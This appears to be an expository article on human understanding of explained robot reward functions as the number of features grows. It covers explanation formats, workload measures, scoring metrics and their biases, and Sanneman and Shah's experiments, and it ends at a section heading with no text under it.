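# How well people understand explained reward functions as the number of features grows

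## Reward functions, features and the ways to explain them

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action of a robot or software agent, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, an engineer normally writes this rule, which is hard for ordinary tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state exactly how much weight to give each factor to drive well. They instead had the machine infer the weights from an expert's demonstrations, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Later systems also learn from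 a person pushing a robot's arm onto a better path or picking the better of two motions.

A machine can infer the wrong reward function, and the teacher may not notice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, but the demonstrations alone don't show whether the teacher is indifferent to the laptop or had too much to attend to. Corrections can be ambiguous too. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the learner can fit the correction but attribute it to the wrong one of these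 changes.

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. A teacher who cannot see this gap has to guess which demonstration would help next. For that reason, Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, looked at ways for the robot to explain its current reward function. An explanation only helps if the person can take it in. One sentence can list three features and their weights, but with twenty features it is much less clear what a reader retains, or whether another form of explanation would work better.

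### The linear reward function

Sanneman and Shah restrict themselves to linear reward functions, the form that Abbeel and Ng used:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here s is the state of the world at one moment, φ(s) is a list of numbers measuring the k features of that state, and w is a list of k weights, where k is the feature count. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A positive weight makes the robot seek out that feature, and a negative weight makes the robot avoid it.

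To score a whole route, one adds up the rewards of the states along it. The weights stay the same at every step, so it makes no difference if one totals each feature along the route first and applies the weights once at the end:

R(route) = w · φ(route), where φ(route) is the sum of φ(s) over all states on the route.

Abbeel and Ng also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Merker and colleagues sum the rewards without discounting, and the example that follows does the same.

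A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it and a person sitting beside it. The robot's reward function has three features, with weights chosen only for illustration: path length (−1), closeness to the laptop (−3) and closeness to the person (−5). The robot can take route A, which is long and stays clear of the person, or route B, which is short and passes close to the person.

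| Feature | Weight | Route A: total | Route A: reward | Route B: total | Route B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | −1 | 10 | −10 | 6 | −6 |
| Closeness to laptop | −3 | 2 | −6 | 1 | −3 |
| Closeness to person | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| **Sum** | | | **−16** | | **−19** |

Route A scores higher, so the robot takes it. The weights work as exchange rates, so the robot will lengthen its path by up to five units to avoid one unit of closeness to the person. The score also depends on how much of each feature a route has. Path length has the smallest weight, but it accounts for most of route A's penalty because the route is long.

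Suppose the teacher wants a weight of −5 for the person but the robot has learned −3. Route B then scores −15, and the robot takes it, carrying hot coffee past someone's elbow, so the error is easy to spot. If the robot has learned −4 instead, route B scores −17 and the robot still takes route A, so the teacher sees nothing wrong. The error would show up in a different choice, such as one between a detour with totals (14, 0, 0) and a short cut with totals (5, 0, 2). The detour scores higher with the correct weights (−14 against −15), but the short cut scores higher with the learned ones (−13 against −14). Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is similarly limited. Their algorithm finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's reward function, but it may never recover that function. Watching a robot do well is therefore weak evidence about its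 weights.

The linear form puts little restriction on the reward function because, as *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) notes, a feature can be any function of the state, however complicated. The stronger assumption is that the robot has the features in advance and learns only the weights, as in the usual setup that Mehta and Losey (2022) describe in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. If the cup-carrying robot has no feature for whether the cup is full, no choice of weights will make it treat a full cup and an empty one differently. A person who reads the complete list of features might notice the omission.

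### Two families of explanation, with three formats each

Sanneman and Shah sort explanations by what they show. Feature-space techniques show the features and their weights. Policy-space techniques show actions in the environment, from which the person must infer the reward. Both aim to help the person understand the features, their weights and what they mean for the robot's behavior.

| Format | Family | What the person would see |
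|---|---|---|
| Full weight list | Feature space | Path length −1, closeness to laptop −3, closeness to person −5 |
| Subset of features | Feature space | Closeness to person −5, closeness to laptop −3 |
| Grouped features | Feature space | Path length −1, closeness to anything a spill would harm −4 |
| Example trajectories | Policy space | The arm carrying the cup along route A, then a very bad route for contrast |
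| Summary of important states | Policy space | A clip of the arm at the point where the routes part, turning toward A |
| Reward split by component | Policy space | At that same point, bars of −10, −6 and 0 for A beside −6, −3 and −10 for B |

Of the six, only the full weight list states the whole reward function directly. Sanneman and Shah identify three possible problems with it. People may be unable to reason about many features at once. The features may mean nothing to them, which is often the case when a neural network produced them. And someone who understands every weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan. Even with three features, a reader has to estimate the totals for both routes and do six multiplications to know which way the arm will go.

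Showing only some of the features reduces that work but can mislead the reader. Sanneman and Shah planned to adapt a method from image and text classifiers that picks the best features to show within a fixed limit. If path length is left out, the reader scores route A at −6 and route B at −13 and correctly expects the robot to take A. If there is also a very roundabout route C with totals (20, 1, 0), the reader scores it at −3 and expects the robot to take it, but the robot scores it at −23 and does not.

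Grouping features covers all of them in less detail. In the cup example, the laptop and the person become one category with a weight of −4, halfway between −3 and −5. Both routes now score −18, so even a reader who does the sum perfectly cannot tell which route the robot will choose. Merging the laptop and the person would have done no harm if both had carried −5, so the damage depends on how different the merged weights are and how often the difference decides a choice. Sanneman and Shah intended to define the groups by hand and fit the weights by regression, which might well produce some number other than −4, but a single weight would still treat the laptop and the person alike.

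Example trajectories illustrate a reward function without showing its numbers. Sanneman and Shah planned to display the routes that the robot's reward function ranks best and worst, and they mention alternatives, such as the route that makes the robot's goal easiest for an observer to guess. Suppose a viewer sees the robot choose A over B and already knows which three features matter. Let a, b and c be the penalties on path length, laptop and person. The viewer can infer that 4a + b is less than 2c. The true penalties (1, 3, 5) satisfy this, but so do (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4). More examples would narrow the range, but some ambiguity always remains because doubling every weight changes no choice.

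Summaries of behavior try to save the viewer time by showing only states that matter. Sanneman and Shah adopt a definition of importance from earlier work by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir. It uses the Q-value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterward. A state is important when the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions is large. At the fork between the two routes, the gap is 3 if these are the only options. On a stretch of table where every option leads to the same total, the gap is 0 and the summary would skip it. Summaries and example trajectories both show the person example behaviors, from which they infer the reward.

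Reward-decomposition bars, which Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, are harder to classify. The chart breaks the Q-value of each action into the parts that come from each component of the reward function. It names features, as a weight list does, but Sanneman and Shah count it as policy-space because it describes a particular action in a particular state. The viewer doesn't have to multiply weights by feature values, but the chart doesn't show the weights. A bar of −10 for closeness to the person could mean 2 units at −5 or 10 units at −1.

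Other researchers classify explanations differently. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) also lists plain-language explanations of why an agent acts as it does, and demonstrations of what it would do if a feature changed. Habibian and colleagues separate implicit communication, where the person learns by watching the robot during teaching, from explicit communication, where the system extracts a signal meant for the person. A display that highlights critical states is explicit in Habibian and colleagues' scheme and policy-space in Sanneman and Shah's. These distinctions matter when comparing studies, because "showing behavior" can mean presenting a carefully selected clip or just letting the person watch the robot during teaching.

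### Feature count and three other kinds of complexity

Sanneman and Shah name four ways in which a situation can be complex. Reward function complexity is the number of features, a definition Sanneman (2023) also gives in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*. Feature complexity is how hard each individual feature is to interpret. Environment complexity covers the size of the state and action sets, whether they are discrete or continuous, and whether the next state depends only on the present one. Situational complexity covers the other tasks the person has to do while receiving the explanation, and how difficult they are.

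The cup example can grow in each of these ways separately. Adding noise, tilt and speed to the three existing features raises the feature count to six. Replacing "closeness to person" with the output of a neural network makes one feature opaque but keeps the count at three. Letting the arm move freely through a room where people walk about enlarges the environment without changing the list of weights. Asking the teacher to answer the phone meanwhile distracts the teacher but doesn't change the robot. A person might do worse in any of the four cases, but only in the first would the feature count be the cause.

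Experiments do not always separate these kinds of complexity. In their 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah proposed a study with four settings: a simple grid world, a simulated moon landing, a domain of threats and waypoints, and the same domain with a second task, monitoring a robot as it crosses rocky ground. Comparing the last two settings isolates situational complexity well. Comparing the grid world with the moon landing does not isolate any one factor, because both the environment and the reward function change. They predicted that feature-space formats would do better where the reward, features and environment are simple, and policy-space formats where they are complex. They also predicted that a second task would hurt understanding under both without changing which family is better. The experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*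 (2022) varied the number of features. Sanneman's thesis also treats the number of simultaneous tasks as "task complexity" and adds "team complexity", the number of agents that share the work.

### Workload

A complete explanation can still fail if it requires too much mental effort. Sanneman and colleagues define mental workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task requires and those the person has available, so it depends on the person and the moment as well as on the explanation. They warn that someone who receives too much information may process only part of it, or none. An explanation with too little information doesn't help with the task either.

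Researchers can measure workload by tracking how well a person performs the main task and a second one alongside it, by recording heart rate, skin responses or eye movements, or by asking the person. To ask, they usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale with 20 intervals. They then rank the six by how much each mattered, which sets the weights for an overall average.

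NASA calls its Task Load Index the gold standard for subjective workload, and Sanneman and colleagues describe it as widely applied and validated. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database were more critical of its development in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). They found that it met 5 of their 13 criteria, with no reported reliability statistic and no test of whether its six ratings measure a single thing. The performance item needs particular care in studies of reward explanations, because people rate how successful they think they were, and a poor self-rating raises the workload score. Someone who suspects they have misread a list of weights will therefore score higher, so the result partly reflects how well people believe they understood.

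## How understanding of an explained reward is scored

A person can find an explanation clear and still misread it, so ratings of its clarity or helpfulness are weak evidence of understanding. Early studies of explained rewards measured quite different things, several of which Sanneman and Shah list. One team asked people how helpful and intelligent the robot seemed. Another counted how often people made correct decisions with the agent's help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had people predict the agent's next action and describe its approach in their own words. A format that does best on one of these measures may not do best on another, so in 2021 Sanneman and Shah proposed a set of four tests for use across formats and environments.

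### The four tests

In a **free description**, people write down how they think the robot makes decisions, including which factors it uses and how much each one matters. Researchers code the answer into a list of features and a list of pairwise comparisons, such as "closeness to the person counts more than path length". They code the robot's true reward function the same way, then divide the number of items that appear in both codings by the number that appear in at least one. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 when the codings match and 0 when they have nothing in common.

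The cup-carrying arm has three features, so its true list has six items: the features and the three comparisons between them. Suppose a participant writes that the robot mostly keeps away from the person and otherwise takes short routes. That gives two features and one comparison, all correct, for a score of 3/6. If the participant also believes that the robot tries to keep the cup level, and ranks this between the other two, the answer has six items, three of them correct. The two lists together now have nine different items, so the score drops to 3/9.

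**Choosing and weighting features from a list.** People see a list of features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the ones they think are relevant and give each a relative weight. Their answers are scored with the same formula. This is easier than free description in one respect, because the list may remind people of features they would not have thought to mention.

**Picking the better trajectory.** People look at several trajectories and choose the one they think the robot's reward function ranks highest. The score is the share of correct choices. The choice of questions matters a lot, because a slightly wrong weight changes the answer only when two trajectories have similar rewards. Sanneman and Shah planned to generate questions with a method proposed by Bıyık and colleagues in 2019, which looks for the questions with the most informative answers.

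**Giving the best demonstration.** People draw or perform the route they think earns the most reward. This is the most demanding task because they have to understand the reward function and then plan with it.

Sanneman and Shah group the description and list tests together because both directly test knowledge of features and weights. The trajectory and demonstration tests form a second group, which concerns the behavior that results from those features and weights. Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the scores within each group, then adding the two subtotals to get an overall score in which all four tests count equally. This total doesn't distinguish a participant who gets perfect scores on the feature tests but fails both behavior tests from one with the opposite results.

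### The two formulas in most use

In their later work, Sanneman and colleagues used one test of each kind. For feature understanding, meaning knowledge of which features count and how they rank, they gave people a fixed list and asked them to rank it by importance. The score is

Feature ranking = |H ∩ T| / |H ∪ T|

where H is the set of pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking and T is the set in the true one. The formula drops the features themselves, since everyone ranks the same list. In the cup example the true order is person, laptop, path length. A participant who answers person, path length, laptop has two of the three comparisons right. Each set has three items, the sets share two, and there are four different items in total, so the score is 2/4.

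The ranking reflects the size of a weight but not its sign. In the sample answer from Sanneman and colleagues' survey, squares worth +1 and squares worth −1 both receive the top rank. A participant who wrongly thought the person had a weight of +5, so that the arm would move toward them, would therefore get full marks for ranking the person first. Watching that participant plan a route would expose the mistake.

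For behavior understanding, which is the ability to predict or produce the behavior that the reward function favors, they used

Best demonstration = 1 − [R(best) − R(person's)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

The true weights determine the rewards of the participant's route, the best route and the worst route. The numerator is the regret, the reward lost by taking the participant's route instead of the best one. Dividing it by the difference in reward between the best and worst possible routes keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the arm can take routes A, B and C, with rewards of −16, −19 and −23, a participant who draws B scores 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

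The 2021 proposal used R(best) alone as the denominator, which breaks down when rewards are negative. With that denominator, route B would score 1 − 3/(−16), or 1.19, and route C would score 1.44, so worse routes would score higher. The newer formula fixes this, but its scores depend on how bad the worst route is. If the arm could also take a route worth −100, drawing B would score 0.96 instead of 0.57, even though the participant drew the same route. A task with no length limit may have no worst route, so Sanneman and colleagues assume a fixed horizon.

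### Evidence that the tests measure two things

The split between feature tests and behavior tests was only a proposal in 2021. Sanneman and Shah examined it in *Validating Metrics for Reward Alignment in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2023). According to Sanneman, whose thesis includes the work, they proposed four metrics for cases where researchers cannot directly observe a person's true reward function, then ran an experiment with human participants, followed by a factor analysis.

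Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between test scores. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a single quantity may account for both. Each test gets a loading, which is roughly how closely its scores follow the underlying quantity. Sanneman and Shah found two components, which they named feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is the similarity between the person's features and weights and the agent's. Policy alignment is the similarity between the behaviors that the two reward functions produce. "Alignment" is the broader term because the same formulas can also measure how well a robot has learned a person's reward function. Here the person is learning the robot's reward function, which is treated as the truth.

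The result supports reporting two scores instead of one total, but it gives less support for relying on any single behavior test. Sanneman and colleagues report that the behavior tests had weaker loadings than the feature tests, probably because people must also translate the reward function into a plan. A score with a weak loading depends more on other things, such as planning skill or luck. Finding no effect on demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence than finding no effect on rankings. Four metrics are also few for a factor analysis, which shows only which scores vary together. The component named policy alignment could partly reflect an ability to plan routes on a grid. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, which varied the number of features, appeared in 2022, before the validation.

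In the cup example, a participant who knows the features better than another can still be worse at predicting what the arm will do. If one participant misses the laptop and gives it a weight of 0, they rank it last instead of second and score 0.50 on feature ranking. But with weights of −1, 0 and −5, route A scores −10, route B −16 and route C −20, so this participant draws route A and gets a perfect demonstration score. Another participant has the order right, and so scores 1 on feature ranking, but thinks the weights are −1, −2 and −2.5. With those weights, route A scores −14 and route B −13, so this participant draws route B and scores 0.57 on demonstration.

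### How the ranking score moves with the feature count

As a reward function gains features, a score of understanding should change only if understanding changes, but the feature-ranking score does not have this property. With k features there are P = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If neither ranking has ties and the person orders c pairs correctly, the two rankings' sets of ordered pairs share c items and together contain 2P − c different ones, so the score is c/(2P − c).

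A person who guesses the order of two features scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.50. Three features have six possible orders. One scores 1, two score 2/4, two score 1/5 and one scores 0, which averages 0.40. The average over the 24 orders of four features is 0.37. As the number of features grows, the average approaches one third, because nearly every guess gets close to half of the P pairs right, which gives a score near (P/2)/(2P − P/2) = 1/3.

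| Feature count | Pairs | Average score from guessing | Score with one neighboring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.37 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.35 | 27/29 = 0.93 |

People who guess get half of the pairs right on average, however many features there are. Their average score still falls as features are added, because a share of correct pairs above half raises the score more than a share equally far below half lowers it, and the share varies more when there are few pairs. A study comparing two features with four could therefore find a drop of 0.13 among people who understood nothing in either condition. If half of a group knew the order perfectly and the other half guessed, the group's average would fall from 0.75 with two features to 0.69 with four.

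In the last column, the score instead rises with the number of features. A participant who confuses two neighboring features scores 0.71 with four features and 0.93 with eight. The mistake is the same in both cases, although the participant with eight features places more pairs correctly. A researcher who looked only at the averages might conclude that people understood the larger reward function better. Subtracting the guessing level and rescaling so that a perfect ranking still scores 1 doesn't remove the difference, since the two scores become about 0.55 and 0.89.

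As features are added, these two shifts bias scores downward for people who are mostly guessing and upward for people who are nearly right. Some declines are real, though. A reader who always retains the top three features in order and guesses the rest scores 1 with three features and about 0.70 with eight, and does know a smaller part of the larger reward function. Raw scores at different feature counts can't distinguish this kind of decline from a decline caused by the scoring arithmetic.

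Scores under the 2021 formula, which also counts the features themselves, change more sharply as features are added. Someone who names every feature correctly and guesses the order averages 0.75 with two features, 0.63 with three and about 0.45 with eight. The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of features, from one comparison for two features to 28 for eight, so naming the features correctly counts for a smaller part of the score.

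Ties also complicate the scoring of grouped features. Sanneman and colleagues let people give the same rank to items that seemed equally important. Suppose four features have different weights, but the explanation merges them into two groups of two. A careful reader ranks one group above the other and ties the features inside each group. That ranking gets four of the six true comparisons right and misses two, for a score of 4/6, or 4/8 if each tie counts as a wrong statement. A reader who breaks the ties by guessing averages 0.73, which is higher than the score for reporting exactly what the explanation contained. Neither reader can reliably score 1, but someone shown the full list of weights can.

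Researchers could report each condition's guessing level next to the score, along with the share of pairs that people got right, which stays at 50 percent under guessing. Asking people to pick the better of two trajectories avoids this problem because the guessing level is 50 percent at any feature count, although the questions may still get harder as features are added.

### How a demonstration can score well without understanding

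The score people can get by guessing on the demonstration test depends on the environment and can be high. In surveys by Sanneman and colleagues, people drew a path of nine squares across a grid, moving only up, down, left or right. A five-by-five grid with the start and goal in opposite corners has only 70 such paths, so a person who picks one at random has a 1 in 70 chance of finding the best, or a better chance if several tie. If the rewards of the 70 paths are spread evenly between the best and the worst, random picks score about 0.5 on average. In the color version of the task, some people who had received completely uninformative explanations still drew the optimal path. With so few paths, researchers can score all of them under the true reward function and publish the average as a baseline.

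A person can also misjudge weights at little cost. Let w be the true weights and v the person's, and let Δ be the feature totals of the best route minus those of the person's route. The regret is w · Δ. The person preferred their own route, so v · Δ is zero or negative, and therefore

regret ≤ (w − v) · Δ

Each mistaken weight can lower the reward of the route a person chooses by at most the size of the error times the difference between that route and the best one on that feature. Suppose that an arm has four features, that the two lightest have weights of −0.2 and −0.3, and that no two routes differ by more than 3 units on either. Someone who swaps these two weights loses at most 0.6 points. If the best and worst routes are 7 points apart, the demonstration score stays above 0.91. The ranking score is 0.71, the same as if the person had swapped the two heaviest features. If the features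 that researchers add to a reward function tend to have small weights, demonstration scores could hold steady while people lose track of more and more features.

Ignoring a feature with a light weight can still lower the score, though. Someone who ignores path length, the lightest feature in the cup example, picks the roundabout route C and scores 0 on this test.

Many different weights also lead to the same route. If the other two weights are correct, any penalty above 3.5 for closeness to the person, even 400, produces route A.

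Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied the same gap in robots that learn weights from people. They used simulated users, so their work concerns the scoring and not human readers. In one example, a vehicle with a limited turning radius trades off path length against jerky motion, and the user weights both at 0.5. One estimate sets the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the other swaps them. The usual measure, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weight lists, is 0.98 for both. Their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52 on the first task but 0.17 and 0 after the goal moves, so the estimate that did worse at first now produces the user's ideal path.

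They then drew random weights for three simulated robot problems with three, four and eight features. For each problem, the average correlation between similarity of weights and reward collected was between 0.41 and 0.45 across 1,000 pairs of user and task. They also proved that the loss of reward has no upper limit in the worst case, even when the weights are close to the true ones. The inequality above suggests why, since routes can differ on a feature by as much as the environment allows. Human misreadings probably follow patterns, such as forgetting the lightly weighted features, so the correlations among people could be higher or lower than those for random weights.

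A single demonstration is evidence about only one task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared the reward earned with the same weights on a training task and a test task, and found average correlations of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 for three problems. The highest was for the problem with eight features, a robot serving drinks, so the feature count alone doesn't determine how well a result carries over to another task. A participant who has to plan several routes, with goals in different places, is less likely to be right by accident.

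The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), needs no route planning. It compares a person's ranking of sets of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function gives them. It does not require a known true reward function, and it is unaffected by potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best behavior. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, those who had the coefficient while choosing a reward function did significantly better. Muslimani and colleagues designed it for choosing reward functions, but a researcher could instead explain a reward function and ask people to rank trajectories according to it. The researcher would set the number of trajectories, so the guessing level could stay constant as the feature count rose. The ranking would still cover only the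 features on which the chosen trajectories differ.

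## Experiments that varied the number of reward features

Very few researchers have varied the number of reward features. Sanneman and Shah did so in 2022, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison. Their results contradict part of what they had predicted in 2021.

### What Sanneman and Shah predicted

Sanneman and Shah predicted in 2021 that feature-space formats would work better in simple settings and policy-space formats in complex ones. One reason to expect this is that each new feature adds a line to a weight list, and two more multiplications for a reader who uses the list to compare two routes. A clip of the arm choosing route A over route B is just as short with twelve features as with three.

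Clips also get harder to interpret as features are added, so a crossover happens only if weight lists get worse faster. A clip that shows a choice between two routes answers one yes-or-no question about the weights, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the rankings the viewer is still considering. Three features have 6 possible rankings, six have 720, and twelve have about 479 million. In the worst case, a viewer who starts with no idea of the ranking needs at least 3 clips for three features, 10 for six and 29 for twelve, however well the researcher picks them.

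### What they found in 2022

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*) groups explanations by the type of information they give. It compares a broad range of formats on reward functions with different numbers of features, using several tests of understanding. The abstract gives the direction of each result but not the effect sizes, feature counts or number of participants.

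Participants had higher workload and lower understanding when reward functions had more features. Direct reward information, the full list of weights, was effective at every feature count, but explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward information were associated with higher workload. Grouped features supported understanding better than any other format except direct information. With many features, they were also associated with lower workload and better participant ratings.

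This supports only half of the crossover prediction. Weight lists did well with few features, as Sanneman and Shah had predicted, but also with many, where behavior formats were predicted to do better. Grouped features, which came second, are also a feature-space format in the 2021 scheme. The 2021 prediction also covered opaque features and complicated environments, which a result about feature count does little to test. Example behaviors might still work better when a neural network produced the features and nobody can name them.

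The phrase "in high complexity settings", which ends the abstract's sentence about grouped features, could apply only to workload and ratings or to understanding as well. If it applies only to workload and ratings, grouped features came second in understanding whatever the number of features. If it also applies to understanding, they beat the remaining formats only when there were many features, and a few example behaviors might have taught people just as much about a small reward function. The grammar slightly favors the first reading, but the second fits better with the cup example, where merging the laptop and the person removes a distinction that a reader of three weights could easily have remembered.

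Directness also differs from completeness. A list of the two heaviest features is direct but incomplete, while a long series of well-chosen clips could convey nearly everything about the weights, but indirectly. Sanneman and Shah link better understanding to directness and higher workload to completeness. A short, direct list might therefore keep much of the benefit with less workload, although a missing feature can mislead the reader, as path length did in the cup example. The formats that gave nearly full information evidently took effort too, so leaving out only a little may not reduce the workload much.

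### How far to trust the decline

If the 2022 tests used the 2021 scoring formula, some of the drop in understanding could come from the scoring, because under that formula people who guess get lower scores as features are added. The workload result doesn't have this problem, because participants rate their own effort on the same scale regardless of the number of features. Higher workload is therefore good evidence that the larger reward functions were harder to deal with, but weaker evidence that people understood them less, since people can work harder and still learn just as much.

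Sanneman and colleagues reviewed earlier research on explanations and workload and found no consistent pattern. In some studies, explanations lowered workload by making critical information easier to find. In others, including the 2022 study, extra information raised workload, and still others found little effect. The tasks may explain part of the difference. An operator who would otherwise have to hunt for one critical fact saves effort when a system displays it, but a participant in a reward study has to learn the whole reward function, so each additional feature gives them more to learn.

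The result for grouped features depends on how good the groups were. Sanneman and colleagues describe the groupings in the 2022 study as hand-crafted, so the researchers decided which features belonged together. Another team might merge features with very different weights, or features that participants don't see as related, and get a worse result. A good result for one set of groups also doesn't show how many groups people can handle. If twelve features were put into four groups, participants would have about as much to remember as with a list of four features. An experiment would have to vary the number of groups and the number of features separately to show which one matters.

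### Several tasks and several robots

Sanneman's 2023 thesis reports experiments in multiple domains that varied the number of features, simultaneous tasks and agents. Its conclusions about the number of features are similar to those of the 2022 study, so it probably includes the 2022 experiments and should not count as an independent replication.

The thesis experiments suggest a trade-off between giving people complete, direct information about the reward function and keeping their workload low. Grouping features was a promising compromise, but Sanneman adds that the groups have to suit the domain, the context and the user, a condition that does not appear in the 2022 abstract. This makes the earlier result less general, because a designer can't assume that any reasonable grouping will rank second to the full list of weights.

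Sanneman's summary combines the experiments, so it doesn't show whether a second task changes which format works best. Sanneman and Shah predicted in 2021 that it would not. The multiple resource model, a widely used account of mental workload that Sanneman and colleagues describe, gives a reason to doubt that prediction. The model divides mental capacity into pools that can fill up independently. Which pools a task uses depends on how information reaches a person, what form it takes in the brain, which stage of processing it needs and how the person responds. Two tasks should interfere most when they use the same pool.

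In the 2021 plan, the second task was monitoring a robot as it crossed rocky ground, which is visual and spatial. A clip of a moving arm would probably compete with that task more than a weight list read aloud would. If the second task were listening to a colleague's instructions, the spoken list would compete more. The better format could therefore depend on the second task, even with the same reward function and number of features.

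In the experiments with several agents, participants rated scenarios more favorably when there were more agents, a less expected result. Sanneman suggests that, for interpretability, simple and separate plans for many agents may be preferable to more complicated plans for a few. Suppose one robot has to serve the coffee, clear the table and sweep the floor, and its reward function has nine features. A reader ranking them all has 36 pairs to compare. If three robots do one job each, with three features apiece, the reader has 3 pairs per robot, or 9 in total.

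None of the three robots' shorter lists states how much spilled coffee matters relative to an unswept floor. A single robot's reward function has a weight for each, and a reader can compare them. When three robots share the work, the trade-off depends on how they coordinate, and a person who understands all three lists may still not know which robot gives way when two need the same space. The shorter lists are also only a guess at why participants preferred more agents, because Sanneman's explanation concerns the plans, not the length of the lists. The finding is based on subjective ratings, so it doesn't show that people understood the agents better.

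### Later studies that changed something else

Sanneman and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring how understanding changes with the number of features, but they varied the explanation and kept the reward function the same size. They divided a five-by-five grid into colored regions and used five levels of detail, from one region to eight. If each square's reward counts as a feature, every condition had 25 features. The experiment tested how compressing a fixed reward function more or less heavily affects understanding. It didn't test whether a full list of weights that works for five features still works for fifteen, which a designer adding features would need to know.

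The other recent user studies of explained rewards mostly compare types of explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), participants saw what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, bars that split the expected reward by component, or both. In the first of its two studies, each person saw every agent with the same type of explanation, and in the second the type changed from one agent to the next.

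Participants had to predict which of two reward components an agent preferred, a question that would be useful in a study of feature count. If people must pick one of the two, guessing is right 50 percent of the time regardless of the number of components, as it is when they pick the better of two trajectories. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three components to 435 with thirty, so a researcher would have to sample them. A random sample would include many easy pairs, such as the heaviest component against the lightest, so average accuracy could stay high even if people lost track of the components in the middle of the ranking.

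Two studies from 2026 measure how well a robot learns from people, so even repeating them with more features would give only indirect evidence about people's understanding. Merker and colleagues varied what a real robot arm did before it asked for new demonstrations. The arm gave no context, acted out what it had learned so far, or named the features it was unsure about. They then trained a reward function on each person's demonstrations and scored the behavior it selected.

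In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants first saw three trajectories that followed the true reward function. They then answered ten questions about which behavior they preferred in each of two tasks. The robot was unsure about the laptop in one task and about the person in the other. The experiment varied how the robot chose its questions and whether it explained them, and again measured the reward function that the robot recovered. Participants also rated how easy the questions were and how well they understood the purpose of the questions, but these ratings don't measure whether participants knew the robot's reward weights.

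### Two points or a curve

The 2022 abstract distinguishes high-complexity settings from others, which implies at least two feature counts. Two counts can show a decline but not its shape, and the shape determines which format to use for a larger reward function. Suppose a study measures the share of feature pairs that people order correctly and gets the following results, invented for illustration.

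| Feature count | Full weight list | Grouped features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The weight list does better than grouped features at both feature counts, but it loses 0.15 between the two measurements, while grouped features lose only 0.04. If both declines continue in a straight line, grouped features overtake the list at about 15 features and lead by 0.72 to 0.65 at 20. If most of the loss instead happens between four and eight features and accuracy then levels off, the list is still ahead at 20. The two measurements fit both patterns equally well. A third measurement at 20 would distinguish them, and several more would show where the decline slows. It must slow eventually, because people who guess still put half of the pairs in the right order.

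Detecting a crossover also takes more participants than detecting a decline. If 25 different people take part in each of the four conditions in the table, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap between formats at one feature count is √(2 × 0.2²/25), or about 0.06. The change in the gap compares four averages instead of two, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.2²/25), or 0.08. The gap in the table shrinks by 0.11, less than one and a half standard errors, so a study of 100 people would fail to detect the change more often than not. Testing the same people in every condition would help, although they might carry over what they learned from one reward function to the next. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 prediction was about this kind of change. Because such a change is harder to detect, their 2022 abstract, which reports lower understanding and no crossover,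 is stronger evidence for a decline than against a crossover.

Adding features usually changes the task as well. Suppose a researcher extends the cup-carrying reward function from three features to six by adding noise, tilt and speed. If the new features have tiny weights, the best route probably stays the same, and people can ignore them and still demonstrate it perfectly. If the weights are large, the best route may change, and the new route might be harder to draw for reasons unrelated to the number of features. The researcher could keep the three original features and their weights at every feature count, and use several table layouts, some in which the new features change the best route and some in which they don't. People who use all the features should do well on both kinds of layout, while people who use only the original three should fail on the layouts where the best route changes.

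## The case for showing every feature and its weight

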